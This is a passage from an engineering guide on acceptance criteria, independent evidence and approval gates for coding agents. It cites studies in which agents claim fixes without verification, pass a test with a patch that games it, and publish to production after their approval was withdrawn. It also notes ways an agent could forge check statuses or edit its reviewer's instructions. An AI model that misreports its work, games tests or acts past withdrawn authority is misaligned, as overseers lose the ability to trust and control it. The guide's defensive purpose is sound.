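Agents don't reliably report such conflicts, and some carry on after reporting them. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but only in its final reply, by which point it had usually followed the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI mentioned it in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 of its runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of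 them.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling agents to follow the existing code in such cases and to point out every inconsistency. With this addition, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. For acceptance criteria, a team should copy only the part about reporting, since existing code is no reason to relax a criterion. The team should also ask for the report before the agent writes any code.

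*Strained Coherence* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which an agent acknowledges a conflict and then acts as if it were settled. Its definition excludes cases where the agent argues explicitly for one side. A team should be stricter when two acceptance criteria clash, because even a good argument doesn't give the agent authority to waive one of them.

### How much to specify

The criteria for the index are far longer than the migration, which has one working line. An engineer who knows enough to write them could have typed that line in a minute. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends even more work: describing every tool call and error condition in the code, and testing for ambiguity by giving the text to two independent implementers and comparing what they build. For the index, that test would mean writing the migration twice just to check the criteria. However, the same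 paper suggests a limit of 1,500 words, and its own example specifies an entire coding agent in 926.

The objection is strong for small changes, but teams can match the criteria to the risk. A spelling correction in a help page needs only the standing requirements. Deleting a column of payment data needs more criteria than adding the index, including a list of every program that reads the column and a rehearsal of restoring it from a backup. Much of the work is also done only once, because the next index on a large table can reuse nearly all of the criteria. The trial takes the most work, but it would be just as necessary if a person had written the migration.

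A few sentences can remove most of the agent's guesswork. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for photo sharing in an app. In four short sentences, the improved request adds the file formats and maximum size, where to store the photos, who may delete them and how much to shrink them.

Agents can do some of the remaining work. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how a team at Salesforce first sent nearly every open question about a specification to an engineer. Most of the answers were already in the repository, so the team had agents find and cite them, and asked engineers only about decisions that a search couldn't settle. On one feature, the only question that reached a person was whether removing a data link should clear the whole field or keep its fixed text. The answer contradicted an assumption elsewhere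 in the draft, so the workflow corrected the criteria and tests before coding continued. A second task needed no human answers. This is the company's own account of two tasks, and it gives no figure for the time saved.

Agents can also draft the criteria. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects and found acceptance criteria in 91% of the specifications committed by agents, compared with 73% of those with no declared agent. The agents' specifications were also more than three times as long. But length doesn't show that anyone read them, and the students edited only 12% of all specifications after implementation started. An agent's draft can contain the same convenient assumptions as its code, so the decision owner should approve the criteria before the agent starts. For the index, reading the five criteria would take her a few minutes, and she might be the one to ask about disk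 space.

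## What counts as external evidence, and how it is tied to the exact change

External evidence is a result or decision from a system or person that the agent can't edit or speak for. For example, the criteria for the payments index require timings, a payment log and a list of changed files. The timings are external evidence if the decision owner gets them from the database engineer who ran the trial, but not if the decision owner reads the same numbers in the agent's closing message.

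### What makes evidence external

Whether a result counts as external evidence depends first on who produced it. If the agent runs the tests in its own workspace and pastes the output into the pull request, that output is part of the agent's report, even if it is accurate. If GitHub runs the same tests and stores the log, the result comes from the platform. Calling a second agent a reviewer doesn't make its verdict independent. Pang and colleagues warn that a reviewer with the same premises and context as the builder may just restate the builder's conclusion.

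The agent must also be unable to change the result. On GitHub, a required check appears as a status on a commit. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, any person or program with write permission can set the state of any check, unless the team selects one app as the expected source. Without that restriction, an agent with the standard write role could post a pass for a test that never ran.

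Finally, evidence about an action should come from a different system than the one that carried it out. For example, MewDesign's release loop checks the running service, because the reply to a deployment request shows only that the request was acceptable. Pang and colleagues call this source-independent verification, and it doesn't require another person or AI model.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, describes an agent that said it had applied a change to its workspace exactly once. The test environment had recorded no such change, and a file was still missing. A "completed" entry in the operation log did not prove that the workspace had changed.

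The index could fail in a similar way. If a second run of the migration skips a broken index, the migration tool records a success even though the database's own catalogue lists the index as invalid, so the catalogue is the better source.

### Ranking the evidence for the index

The table is in order of strength as evidence about how the index behaves, except for the last row.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
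|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent has stopped work and describes it this way | Anything |
| A test that the agent ran locally | The code probably ran in the agent's workspace | The agent chose the test, the data and which output to show |
| A required check | The migration runs on a small database and the normal tests pass | The plain `CREATE INDEX` command passes too |
| A trial on a full-size staging copy | Payments continue during the build, and lookups use the index | The live server may have less disk space or heavier traffic |
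| A measurement of the running system | Payments continued and lookups became faster in production | The next busy day may differ |
| The decision owner's approval | A person with the authority to do so accepts this change and its risks | She may have misread the evidence |

Measuring the running system gives the strongest evidence about the index, but it comes too late to justify the merge. The full-size trial is the best evidence available for that decision. The approval records permission, which test data can't do, but it adds no evidence about the database. A strong result for one claim also can't make up for missing evidence for another. The trial doesn't test whether the rest of the service still works, so the team also needs the required check.

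Agents often leave out even the weaker kinds of evidence. *Soei* (2026) analysed 45 real coding-agent sessions and estimates that 57.8% of the to-do items agents marked complete after an edit had no proof between the edit and the completion mark.

### When the agent's code helps produce the result

A required check runs on the platform's machines, but it executes code that the agent wrote, and that code can affect the result even if the agent doesn't touch a test. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined 118 repair attempts by two small open models on 31 tasks. Gao counted a completion as supported only if both named checks had passed on the exact final version of the code. If a check crashed before reaching the operation it was meant to test, Gao recorded the result as unknown.

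In one attempt on Django, a web framework, the agent's edit used a name it had not imported. The test program also called the edited function while starting up, so both sets of tests stopped before they reached the selected tests. The agent nevertheless claimed a fix. Gao then used the original function for the start-up and restored the agent's version before the selected tests, which ran and failed.

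Another case is harder to catch because the check passed. The task was to fix a wrapper around an output stream in Django, whose `flush` command did nothing when it should have sent any waiting text onward immediately. The official test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush occurred at any point. One model's patch triggered a flush on every write, so it passed the test even though the `flush` command still did nothing.

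When Gao repeated the experiment but cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command, the patch failed. It also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before the patch. The other model's patch forwarded the command properly and passed. The two patches had identical results on the official test, so that test alone could not distinguish them.

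Both models are much weaker than current commercial agents, and Gao doesn't claim to know how common these failures are. But the flush test met every condition for external evidence. Its result came from the test program, the agent hadn't edited the test, and the result applied to the final code. Even so, it supported only the claim that some flush had occurred. Similarly, a fast lookup may not mean the database used the index, because that customer's rows may already have been in memory. The criteria therefore require the query plan as well as the timing.

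According to GitHub, a required check counts as satisfied if its status is successful, skipped or neutral. If the payments team's check skips the full-size trial because no copy of the database is available, the merge can therefore go ahead without the trial. The check's script should report a failure in that case so that the merge is blocked.

### The evidence record

Pang and colleagues store each piece of evidence as a record with six fields: the claim, the artifact (the thing being checked), its version, the verifier, the result and the time. For commit `7be03d1`, some records might look like this.

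| Claim | Artifact | Version | Verifier | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal tests pass | Proposed code | `7be03d1` | GitHub Actions | Pass | 11:05 |
| Payments continue during the build | Migration | `7be03d1` | Database engineer | Pass | 13:50 |
| The agent may merge into main before 18:00 | Pull request | `7be03d1` | Decision owner | Granted | 14:05 |

A team would probably add a link to the underlying log, so that the decision owner can check the result for herself.

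The rule for accepting the work is short. If $E_{req}$ is the set of required claims and $H$ is the head revision, then

$$\forall q \in E_{req}\ \exists e:\ e.claim = q \wedge e.version = H \wedge e.result = pass$$

Every required claim needs a record that supports it, refers to the head revision and has passed. The code review and the approval must refer to the same revision.

The version field catches the ordinary mistake of editing code after testing it. *Soei* estimates that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without any independent verification after the last edit (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). An "all tests passed" message could therefore be true only of an earlier version of the code. If the record includes a hash, a program can detect that the code has changed without having to judge by how much.

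A commit hash also lets a team connect records from different systems. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes records that identify both an agent's coding session and a separate review agent's verdict by the commit hash. For a customer-support case, which has no commit, the record refers to the session log instead.

### One late commit

In the original example, the merge service checked commit `7be03d1` at 2:20 and merged it. Suppose instead that an engineer reads the pull request at 2:10 and comments that the recovery instructions are hard to follow. The agent rewrites them and pushes a new commit, `c92fa14`. It also removes `CONCURRENTLY` from the migration to simplify the instructions, since a plain index build that fails leaves nothing to clean up.

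The pull request has the same title and branch as before. GitHub runs the normal tests on `c92fa14`, and they pass. The trial result and the approval still refer to `7be03d1`, an earlier revision than the one about to be merged, so the approval is stale. At 2:20 the merge service compares the hash in the grant with the head revision, finds a mismatch and blocks the merge.

The agent requests a new grant, and the gate blocks the request again because `c92fa14` has no trial result. The database engineer repeats the trial, and this time payments stop for several minutes, so the new commit fails the second criterion. If the merge service had checked only for an approval on the pull request and passing tests on the latest commit, it would have merged the new commit, and the index build would have interrupted payments.

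The rule applies equally when the agent corrects only a spelling mistake in a comment, which can seem wasteful if the trial takes forty minutes. The team could decide in advance to replace the second trial with a script that removes the comments from both versions and confirms that the remaining commands are identical. The script's result would be a new record for the new commit. The decision owner would still have to approve that commit, but this would take her a minute.

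GitHub can automatically discard an approval when the code changes afterwards, if the team switches the option on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from a foundation for open-source security, recommends doing so because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge. With this setting, reviewers regularly have to approve again. At a fintech startup, later changes voided approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests, according to *Who Approved This?* (2026). In 2023, GitHub closed a related gap by counting an approval only towards the pull request on which the reviewer gave it (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*).

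The main branch can also change while a pull request waits. Suppose a colleague merges a migration at 2:15 that renames the column `customer_id` to `account_id`. The index migration is in a separate file, so Git finds no conflict. The pull request's head revision is still `7be03d1`, and every record still matches, but the index migration will fail because `customer_id` no longer exists.

GitHub's option for stale approvals wouldn't necessarily help. It discards approvals when the merge base (the last commit the two branches share) changes, but new commits on main don't change the merge base until someone brings them into the agent's branch. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for software production, therefore recommends running the tests on a trial merge of the two branches rather than on the proposed branch alone. Those tests would reveal the missing column, as long as they run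 after the colleague's merge.

A cautious team could make its grants depend on the revision of main as well as the head revision, but this is impractical in a busy repository. SLSA gives the example of 60 merges an hour, which leaves about one minute to test and review a change before main moves again. Large organisations often collect approved changes on a separate branch, called a merge train, and merge them together. The final commit doesn't exist until the train is complete, so nobody can approve its hash in advance. SLSA requires the platform to certify that the result contains the approved changes, applied in order, and nothing else.

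### Commit-time authorization

A hash ties an approval to the code, but a merge can also depend on whether the approval is still in force and whether other facts have changed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a general rule for such cases called commit-time authorization. "Commit" is broader here than in Git and means the moment when a system makes any change permanent, such as when it updates a customer's account, publishes code or deploys a new version.

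The rule uses five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What must be true at the moment of writing | For the payments index |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A trusted issuer's approval covers this exact change and is still in force | The decision owner hasn't withdrawn permission to merge `7be03d1`, and it is before six |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The payments table is still on the server for which she approved the change |
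| Dependency | Earlier steps are complete | The full-size trial has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved change | The request is to merge `7be03d1` into main |
| Eligibility | The route for the change is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

Together, these pieces form a justification, $J$, with a grant $g$, premises $P$, dependencies $O$, a binding $b$ and eligibility $e$. Let $c$ be the exact change and $\sigma$ the true state of the systems involved, with $x = (\sigma, c)$. The policy $\Pi$ lists which evidence the change needs and who may issue it. The justification is valid under these conditions:

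$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Valid}_\Pi(x,J) \equiv\ & \mathrm{Shape}_\Pi(J) \wedge \mathrm{Trusted}_\Pi(J) \wedge \mathrm{Coherent}(J) \\
& \wedge \mathrm{Live}_\sigma(g,c) \wedge \mathrm{Current}_\sigma(P) \wedge \mathrm{Ready}_\sigma(O) \\
& \wedge \mathrm{Bound}(b,c) \wedge \mathrm{Eligible}_\sigma(e)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line means that the justification has every required piece exactly once, each piece comes from an issuer trusted for that piece under the policy, and all the pieces carry this justification's identifier. The other two lines restate the conditions in the table. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the justification is invalid if any condition fails.

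There may be several justifications, for example if two people have approved the same merge. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of them, the system may make the change when

$$\mathrm{CTA}_\Pi(x,\mathcal{C}) \equiv \exists J \in \mathcal{C}.\ \mathrm{Valid}_\Pi(x,J)$$

At least one justification must be valid on its own. If one approver withdraws, the other's approval is enough, as long as it meets every condition.

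The coherence condition is easy to overlook. Santos-Grueiro explains it with an agent trying to update ticket 42 in a tracking system. One person gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. Another person gives approval 4 for version 8 and then withdraws it, while approval 3 remains in force.

Suppose the system checks separately for an approval in force and a claim that matches the current version. Approval 3 passes the first check because nobody has withdrawn it, and the claim that came with approval 4 passes the second. Both are genuine, so the system updates the ticket. But no approval in force covers the update, because the person who gave approval 3 never saw version 8 and the person who gave approval 4 withdrew it. The coherence condition prevents this update because it requires the approval and the claim to carry the same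 identifier, and these two carry different ones.

A merge script could make the same error if it checked separately that the pull request had a live approval and that someone had once approved the head revision. The grant in the payments example avoids this because it contains the hash itself. Facts outside the commit, such as which server holds the table, still need a reliable link to the approval that relied on them.

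The check must also happen at the moment of writing. If the merge service confirms the grant and merges a second later, the decision owner could withdraw permission in between. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the check and the write to happen as one atomic step, so that nothing can come between them. This is straightforward if one database holds both the approval and the thing to be changed. If they are in separate services, the approval service can issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact change. The writing service then uses up the reservation and makes the change in one step.

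A reservation can remain valid after someone withdraws the original approval. If it lasts one second, a withdrawal might take a little over a second to have any effect, allowing for differences between the services' clocks. The payments merge service has a similar problem because it marks the grant as used before it merges, and from then on the decision owner can no longer stop the merge.

### Evidence from products and experiments

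Widely used products have already taken actions that didn't match what the user approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the flaws. In twelve cases, the product went beyond what the user had approved, although nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor, for example, showed users a command but hid its arguments. When a user approved a plugin at a fixed commit, Claude Code could instead load the latest commit on a branch with the same name as the fixed commit. In the other five cases, an approval remained usable after a relevant fact had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script that someone had rewritten since the approval.

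Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they can't show how common the problem is across products. None involves mixing two approvals, which Santos-Grueiro demonstrated only in constructed tests.

The experiment closest to the payments example used OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. In each of two tasks, an agent had to fix an old bug in Requests, a Python library, then test the fix, commit it and publish it to a production branch. A release service outside the agent's sandbox held the approvals. Each of five models attempted both tasks twice in each condition. In some conditions, the service withdrew the production approval just after the agent had read it. Agents had instructions to publish to staging, which had its own approval, if they lost permission for production.

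GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 together made twelve attempts in each condition. When the release service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, all twelve attempts published to production after the approval was silently withdrawn. When the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication, none did. With the added check, the service still accepted all twelve publications when the approval remained in force. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, rarely got as far as publishing anything.

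One service checked the approval and the other didn't, which makes the contrast of twelve to none less surprising. It is more informative that none of the agents checked whether the approval was still in force before trying to publish. Their code passed the tests in every case, including the unauthorised publications, so passing the tests did not show that an agent had permission to publish.

After the refusal, agents published to staging in eleven of the twelve attempts and stopped in one. None kept trying to reach production. The instructions had offered staging as an alternative, so the result may not apply to agents whose only permitted option is to stop.

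A larger experiment tested whether agents would respect a withdrawn approval with no gate to stop them. In 18 tasks on small local services, the system withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on while the agent was working. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised.

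| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service declined some requests under its cyber misuse rules. In some runs without a signal, the agent had no way to learn of the withdrawal, so those failures aren't evidence of carelessness. When the agents had a tool for checking, GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet used it in only 12. A team should therefore notify the agent when someone withdraws a grant, instead of expecting the agent to check. The gate is still necessary because the withdrawal could come after the last message the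 agent reads.

When these services did have a gate, agents varied more in how well they recovered. Each model had 42 protected runs in which it could still finish in a permitted way, such as by renewing an outdated fact. GPT found the permitted way in 30 of those runs, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, selects a valid justification before the service makes the change. It added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. The complete process took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one on average. These figures exclude the time people spend deciding, which is far longer.

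Requiring an exact version match can be a greater burden than the check itself. When sixteen processes tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded each time, because its change made the other fifteen reservations out of date. If every grant depended on the exact revision of main, each merge would likewise invalidate the grants for all other pending merges.

### What the guarantee assumes

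Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a system that follows the rule never makes an unauthorised change. The proof covers a simplified model of the system and depends on several assumptions.

The issuers of evidence must be trustworthy, because anyone who takes over the approval service can issue valid grants for anything. Issuers must also give every justification a unique identifier, or pieces of two approvals could pass as a single justification.

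The policy must list every relevant premise, because the gate can't check one that nobody listed, such as free disk space. But irrelevant premises can block legitimate work. In one test, an approval covered the whole ticket, so the system refused the agent's update after a change to a field the agent never read.

Every change must also go through the gate, so the proof doesn't cover a team that has left an old account with merge permission.

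A competing paper reports a much worse result for a reimplementation of the design, with 44.5% of changes invalid in a set of attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and final check. The disagreement is hard to settle without a shared test, but it suggests that a team could lose much of the protection by implementing the rule differently.

### A gate for claims of completion

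Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, apply a similar idea earlier, when a system decides whether to report a task as complete. A worker agent can claim to have finished, but a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier can read the work and the evidence but can't change either. If it could repair a faulty patch and then approve it, the records would no longer distinguish checking from repair.

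The verifier accepts a claim only if eleven conditions hold. These include that the success criteria are up to date, the evidence is sufficient, someone is responsible for the task, and no blocker or veto remains. Otherwise the system withholds the claim and records whether the task is blocked, has failed, or is waiting for a decision on the next step. For the index, this would stop the agent from reporting success without a trial result. The check at the moment of merging would still be needed, because the decision owner could withdraw permission after the verifier had accepted the claim.

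Nguyen and Tran present the design as an architecture and don't claim that it improves performance or safety. Their records show 1,791 successes among 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, but this 99.5% isn't a success rate for tasks. A single reporting source produced nearly all the events, and only 17 came from production. They also tested an automatic adviser designed to predict which claims the verifier would block. It flagged 518 cases and was right about two, so they didn't let it block anything.

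## Assigning the decision to a named role

The rule "a human approves" doesn't specify which human. On GitHub, unless the team adds further rules, an approval from any reviewer with write permission counts. For the payments index, that reviewer could be a web designer who has never worked with PostgreSQL and approves the change because the tests passed. The rule would then be met even though nobody who understands the payments table had looked at the change.

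### What a decision owner needs

A team assigns the decision in advance to a role, such as "payments database lead", so that one person is accountable for it. The team names a role rather than an individual because people change jobs, and it records who held the role on the day of each decision.

The lead's scope should follow the risk, so she decides on migrations to the payments database, not on every change in the repository. By accepting a migration, she confirms that the evidence meets the criteria and that the team will take the remaining risk. The person who requested the index, not the lead, should be able to justify why support staff need it. If one pull request changes both a migration and the payment page, the owner of each part needs to approve it.

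She also has to be competent to judge the evidence. She should notice if the trial simulated night-time traffic, when few people pay, but she needn't be able to write the migration faster than the agent. Seniority is only a rough guide to this competence. Press reports in March 2026 said Amazon required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Even if the reports are accurate, such a rule doesn't ensure that the engineer knows the system or has time to study the change.

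The lead might need 15 minutes to read the migration, the payment log and the query plan for the index. Her manager has to count that time as part of her job, because otherwise she will fit the reading in between her other tasks.

She must be able to refuse because evidence is missing, without proving a fault, and her refusal must keep the merge blocked. A manager who still wants the index shouldn't be able to go to another reviewer for approval. If the company lets managers overrule her, a manager who does so should issue the grant in their own name and become the decision owner for that change.

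A deputy decides when the lead is away or has requested the change herself. The deputy needs the same competence as the lead, and needs the platform permissions before the lead's first absence. If neither of them answers by a stated time, the request lapses and write authority stays off. The log should distinguish lapses from refusals, because only a refusal gives the agent a reason it can act on. Frequent lapses suggest that the lead needs more time or a second deputy.

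### The assignment for the payments index

The payments team could write the assignment in a few sentences:

> The payments database lead accepts or refuses every migration on the payments database. The ledger database lead is her deputy, and decides when the payments lead is away or has requested the change herself. Either lead may refuse a migration because evidence is missing. If neither has answered by six o'clock on the working day after the evidence is complete, the request lapses and the agent may not merge.

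The other tasks go to other people or to software.

| Task | Who does it | What they may not do on this change |
|---|---|---|
| Request the index and draft the criteria | A payments engineer | Accept the change |
| Write the migration | The agent | Approve, merge without a grant, or edit the criteria |
| Run the full-size trial | A database engineer | Edit the migration, or accept the change |
| Try out the recovery instructions | An on-call engineer | Help to write them |
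| Accept or refuse | The payments database lead, or her deputy | Accept a change they requested |
| Run the merge | The merge service | Issue grants, or edit the branch rules |

A smaller team can combine some of these tasks. The lead could run the trial herself, although nobody else would then check her reading of the result. The requester shouldn't also accept the change, because they want the index and may have caused the mistake with an unclear request. Two engineers can accept the changes each other requested, but then changes stop whenever one of them is on holiday. A developer who works alone can't separate the roles, but withholding the agent's merge permission still gives them a chance to read each change before it is merged.

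### Writing the assignment into GitHub

In the payments repository, the `CODEOWNERS` file could assign the migrations and the gate's own files in two lines:

```
/migrations/  @acme/payments-db-owners
/.github/     @acme/platform-team
```

The first team should contain only the lead and her deputy. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that one owner's approval is enough, so if the database engineer also belonged to the team, his approval could replace the lead's. GitHub automatically asks owners to review changes to their files, but it requires an owner's approval before a merge only if an administrator has turned on that setting. GitHub reads the `CODEOWNERS` file from the branch that the pull request would change, so the agent can't add a new owner in the same pull request that needs an owner's approval. The second line protects the `CODEOWNERS` file itself, if the file is in the `.github/`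 folder. Without that line, anyone with write permission could approve a pull request that changes the owners.

Small errors in the CODEOWNERS file can leave the migrations with no owner or the wrong one. If somebody misspells the team's name, or the team loses its write permission, GitHub assigns nobody. It also skips any line with invalid syntax. When several lines match a file, only the last one counts, so a colleague who adds a general rule for `.sql` files at the bottom could make a different team the owner of the migrations. A file with no owner needs no owner's approval, so these errors can let changes through without the intended team's approval. GitHub lists syntax errors when someone opens the CODEOWNERS file, and a team could also run a script to confirm that every migration folder still has the intended owner.

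An administrator can enforce the same assignment more directly with GitHub's required reviewer rule, which requires a set number of approvals from a given team for files that match a pattern (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). In GitHub's example, the data platform team must review every change to a `.sql` file, which would include the index. Code-owner files remain useful for naming individuals and for requesting reviews that aren't compulsory.

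Neither tool brings in the deputy when the lead doesn't answer. An unapproved pull request stays open and can't be merged, but nobody is notified when the deadline passes. The lead may not know about the pull request, because GitHub doesn't automatically request reviews from code owners on drafts. GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, opens its pull requests as drafts and can't mark them as ready, so someone on the team has to. The assignment should make this the requester's job.

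### Separate identities for agents

These rules work only if GitHub can distinguish agents from people, which it can't do reliably when agents work through a person's account, as they do at MewDesign. Copilot's cloud agent, by contrast, has its own identity. GitHub records Copilot as the author of its commits and the person who requested the work as co-author. Each commit is signed and links to the agent's session log. The agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request.

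According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub also doesn't count an approval from the person who requested the work toward the required number, so someone else must approve the pull request. The requester can still submit an approval, which may confuse a colleague who sees it. Without this rule, an engineer could have Copilot write a change and then approve it alone, even in a repository that required one approval. The rule also covers automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event. GitHub attributes their pull requests to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve them.

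An engineer can get around the restriction by asking a colleague to make the request. The restriction may also fail to protect a team that uses another company's agent under a separate account, because GitHub might have no record of who requested the work. In that case, the merge service should compare the requester named in the task with the person who issued the grant, and refuse the merge if they are the same person.

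Two changes GitHub made in 2026 could remove the second person. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's code reviewer could automatically review pull requests from the cloud agent. In September, it let administrators count the reviewer's approvals, and the announcement lists no exception for code that Copilot wrote. An engineer might therefore request a change, have one Copilot product write it and another approve it, and then merge it.

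The reviewer is also less independent because it reads the repository's custom instructions from the branch under review, so an agent that edits `AGENTS.md` on that branch can change its own reviewer's guidance. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, so a team that wants automatic approval for help pages can still exclude migrations. The rule requiring approval from the database owners would also still apply.

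### What outside standards require

Accountants have long split sensitive tasks between people, a practice called separation of duties. The clerk who enters an invoice, for example, can't also release the payment. Fraud then takes two people, and the second person may also notice an honest mistake. In software, separation of duties usually means the author of a change can't be the only person who accepts it.

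Business customers often ask a payments company for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Among other steps, criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to software, infrastructure, data and procedures to meet its objectives. It doesn't explicitly require two reviewers or an approver other than the author.

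The company chooses its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they satisfy the criterion. A Type 2 report, which is more thorough, also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. If the payments company's control is that the database lead approves every migration, the accountant can report any migration she didn't approve as an exception. Another company might meet CC8.1 with a different control. SOC 2 therefore doesn't require two-person review, and a team that wants it should justify it by the risk.

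Level 4, the highest level in the source track of the voluntary security standard SLSA, requires at least two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a separate reviewer, or two reviewers.

When an agent uploads a change under its own account, only the second option is available, so one human approval isn't enough. The engineer who requested the index doesn't obviously count as the other person, because SLSA requires agreement to the final revision and the request came before the code existed. The payments team could have both the database engineer and the lead review `7be03d1`. If Copilot had written the commit, the team would have to set GitHub to require two approvals, and both would have to come from people other than the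 requester. A one-line change would then involve three people, which is a lot for a small company.

SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", meaning automation that the organisation authorises for defined contexts and whose identity and code no single person can influence. One example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside software libraries. The merge service could qualify, but a coding agent probably shouldn't, because one person's request or a malicious sentence in a bug report can change what it writes even if its code doesn't change.

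The European Union's AI Act describes a role much like the decision owner's. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

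Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A coding agent that adds an index would normally fall outside them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act doesn't generally require two people to check a high-risk system's result, though Article 14 does for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

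The payments team can still use Article 26 as a checklist. For example, a lead who can read a query plan but can't stop the merge has the competence it lists but not the authority. The article doesn't specify who decides when the lead is away or what happens if she doesn't answer, so the team has to add those rules.

### How open-source projects assign responsibility

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, so they hold the person who submits a change responsible for it and decide separately whether to accept it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line. Contributors use this line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, and only a person can legally do that. The line doesn't certify the code's quality, so the policy also requires the person to review all the AI-generated code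 and take full responsibility for the contribution.

The same document includes a procedure for assistants that find and fix bugs. If the assistant couldn't reproduce the bug, or build or test a fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. The assistant must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

The kernel project also tried to make contributors disclose their use of AI. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* traces the policy to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed on human accountability and disclosure. Contributors had to add an `Assisted-by` tag naming the tool and model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the tag to "LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. In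 the discussion of that patch, the documentation maintainer noted that at least one colleague was removing the tags before applying patches.

Few contributors used the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that it appeared on 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in one development cycle. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. In October 2026, the maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions it.

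Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that bad-faith submissions would be harder to filter out without some other form of disclosure, according to the Russian-language report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that developers should have to understand their work, whatever tools they use. Torvalds's standard is suitable for deciding who is responsible, but a maintainer can't tell from a patch whether its sender understands it. Pinchart's concern is also reasonable, though a tag that most AI users leave out wouldn't do much to address it.

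The LLVM compiler project adopted a policy in January 2026 that partly deals with this problem. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review AI-generated work before asking anyone else to review it. They must also be able to answer questions about the work, so reviewers can test whether they understand it. The contributor counts as the author and is accountable for the change. The policy also asks contributors to label work with a lot of AI-generated material, and bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval.

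Other projects refuse AI-generated code. *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* cites NetBSD, an operating system that has banned it since 2024, and COSMIC, a desktop environment from the computer maker System76. A ban depends on contributors' honesty, just as the kernel's tag did. A company can identify its agents' code more easily because it controls the accounts they use and can have the platform record the author of every commit.

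### The moral crumple zone

Naming a decision owner can also give a company someone convenient to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, made this objection to human oversight in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the system and its makers, by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

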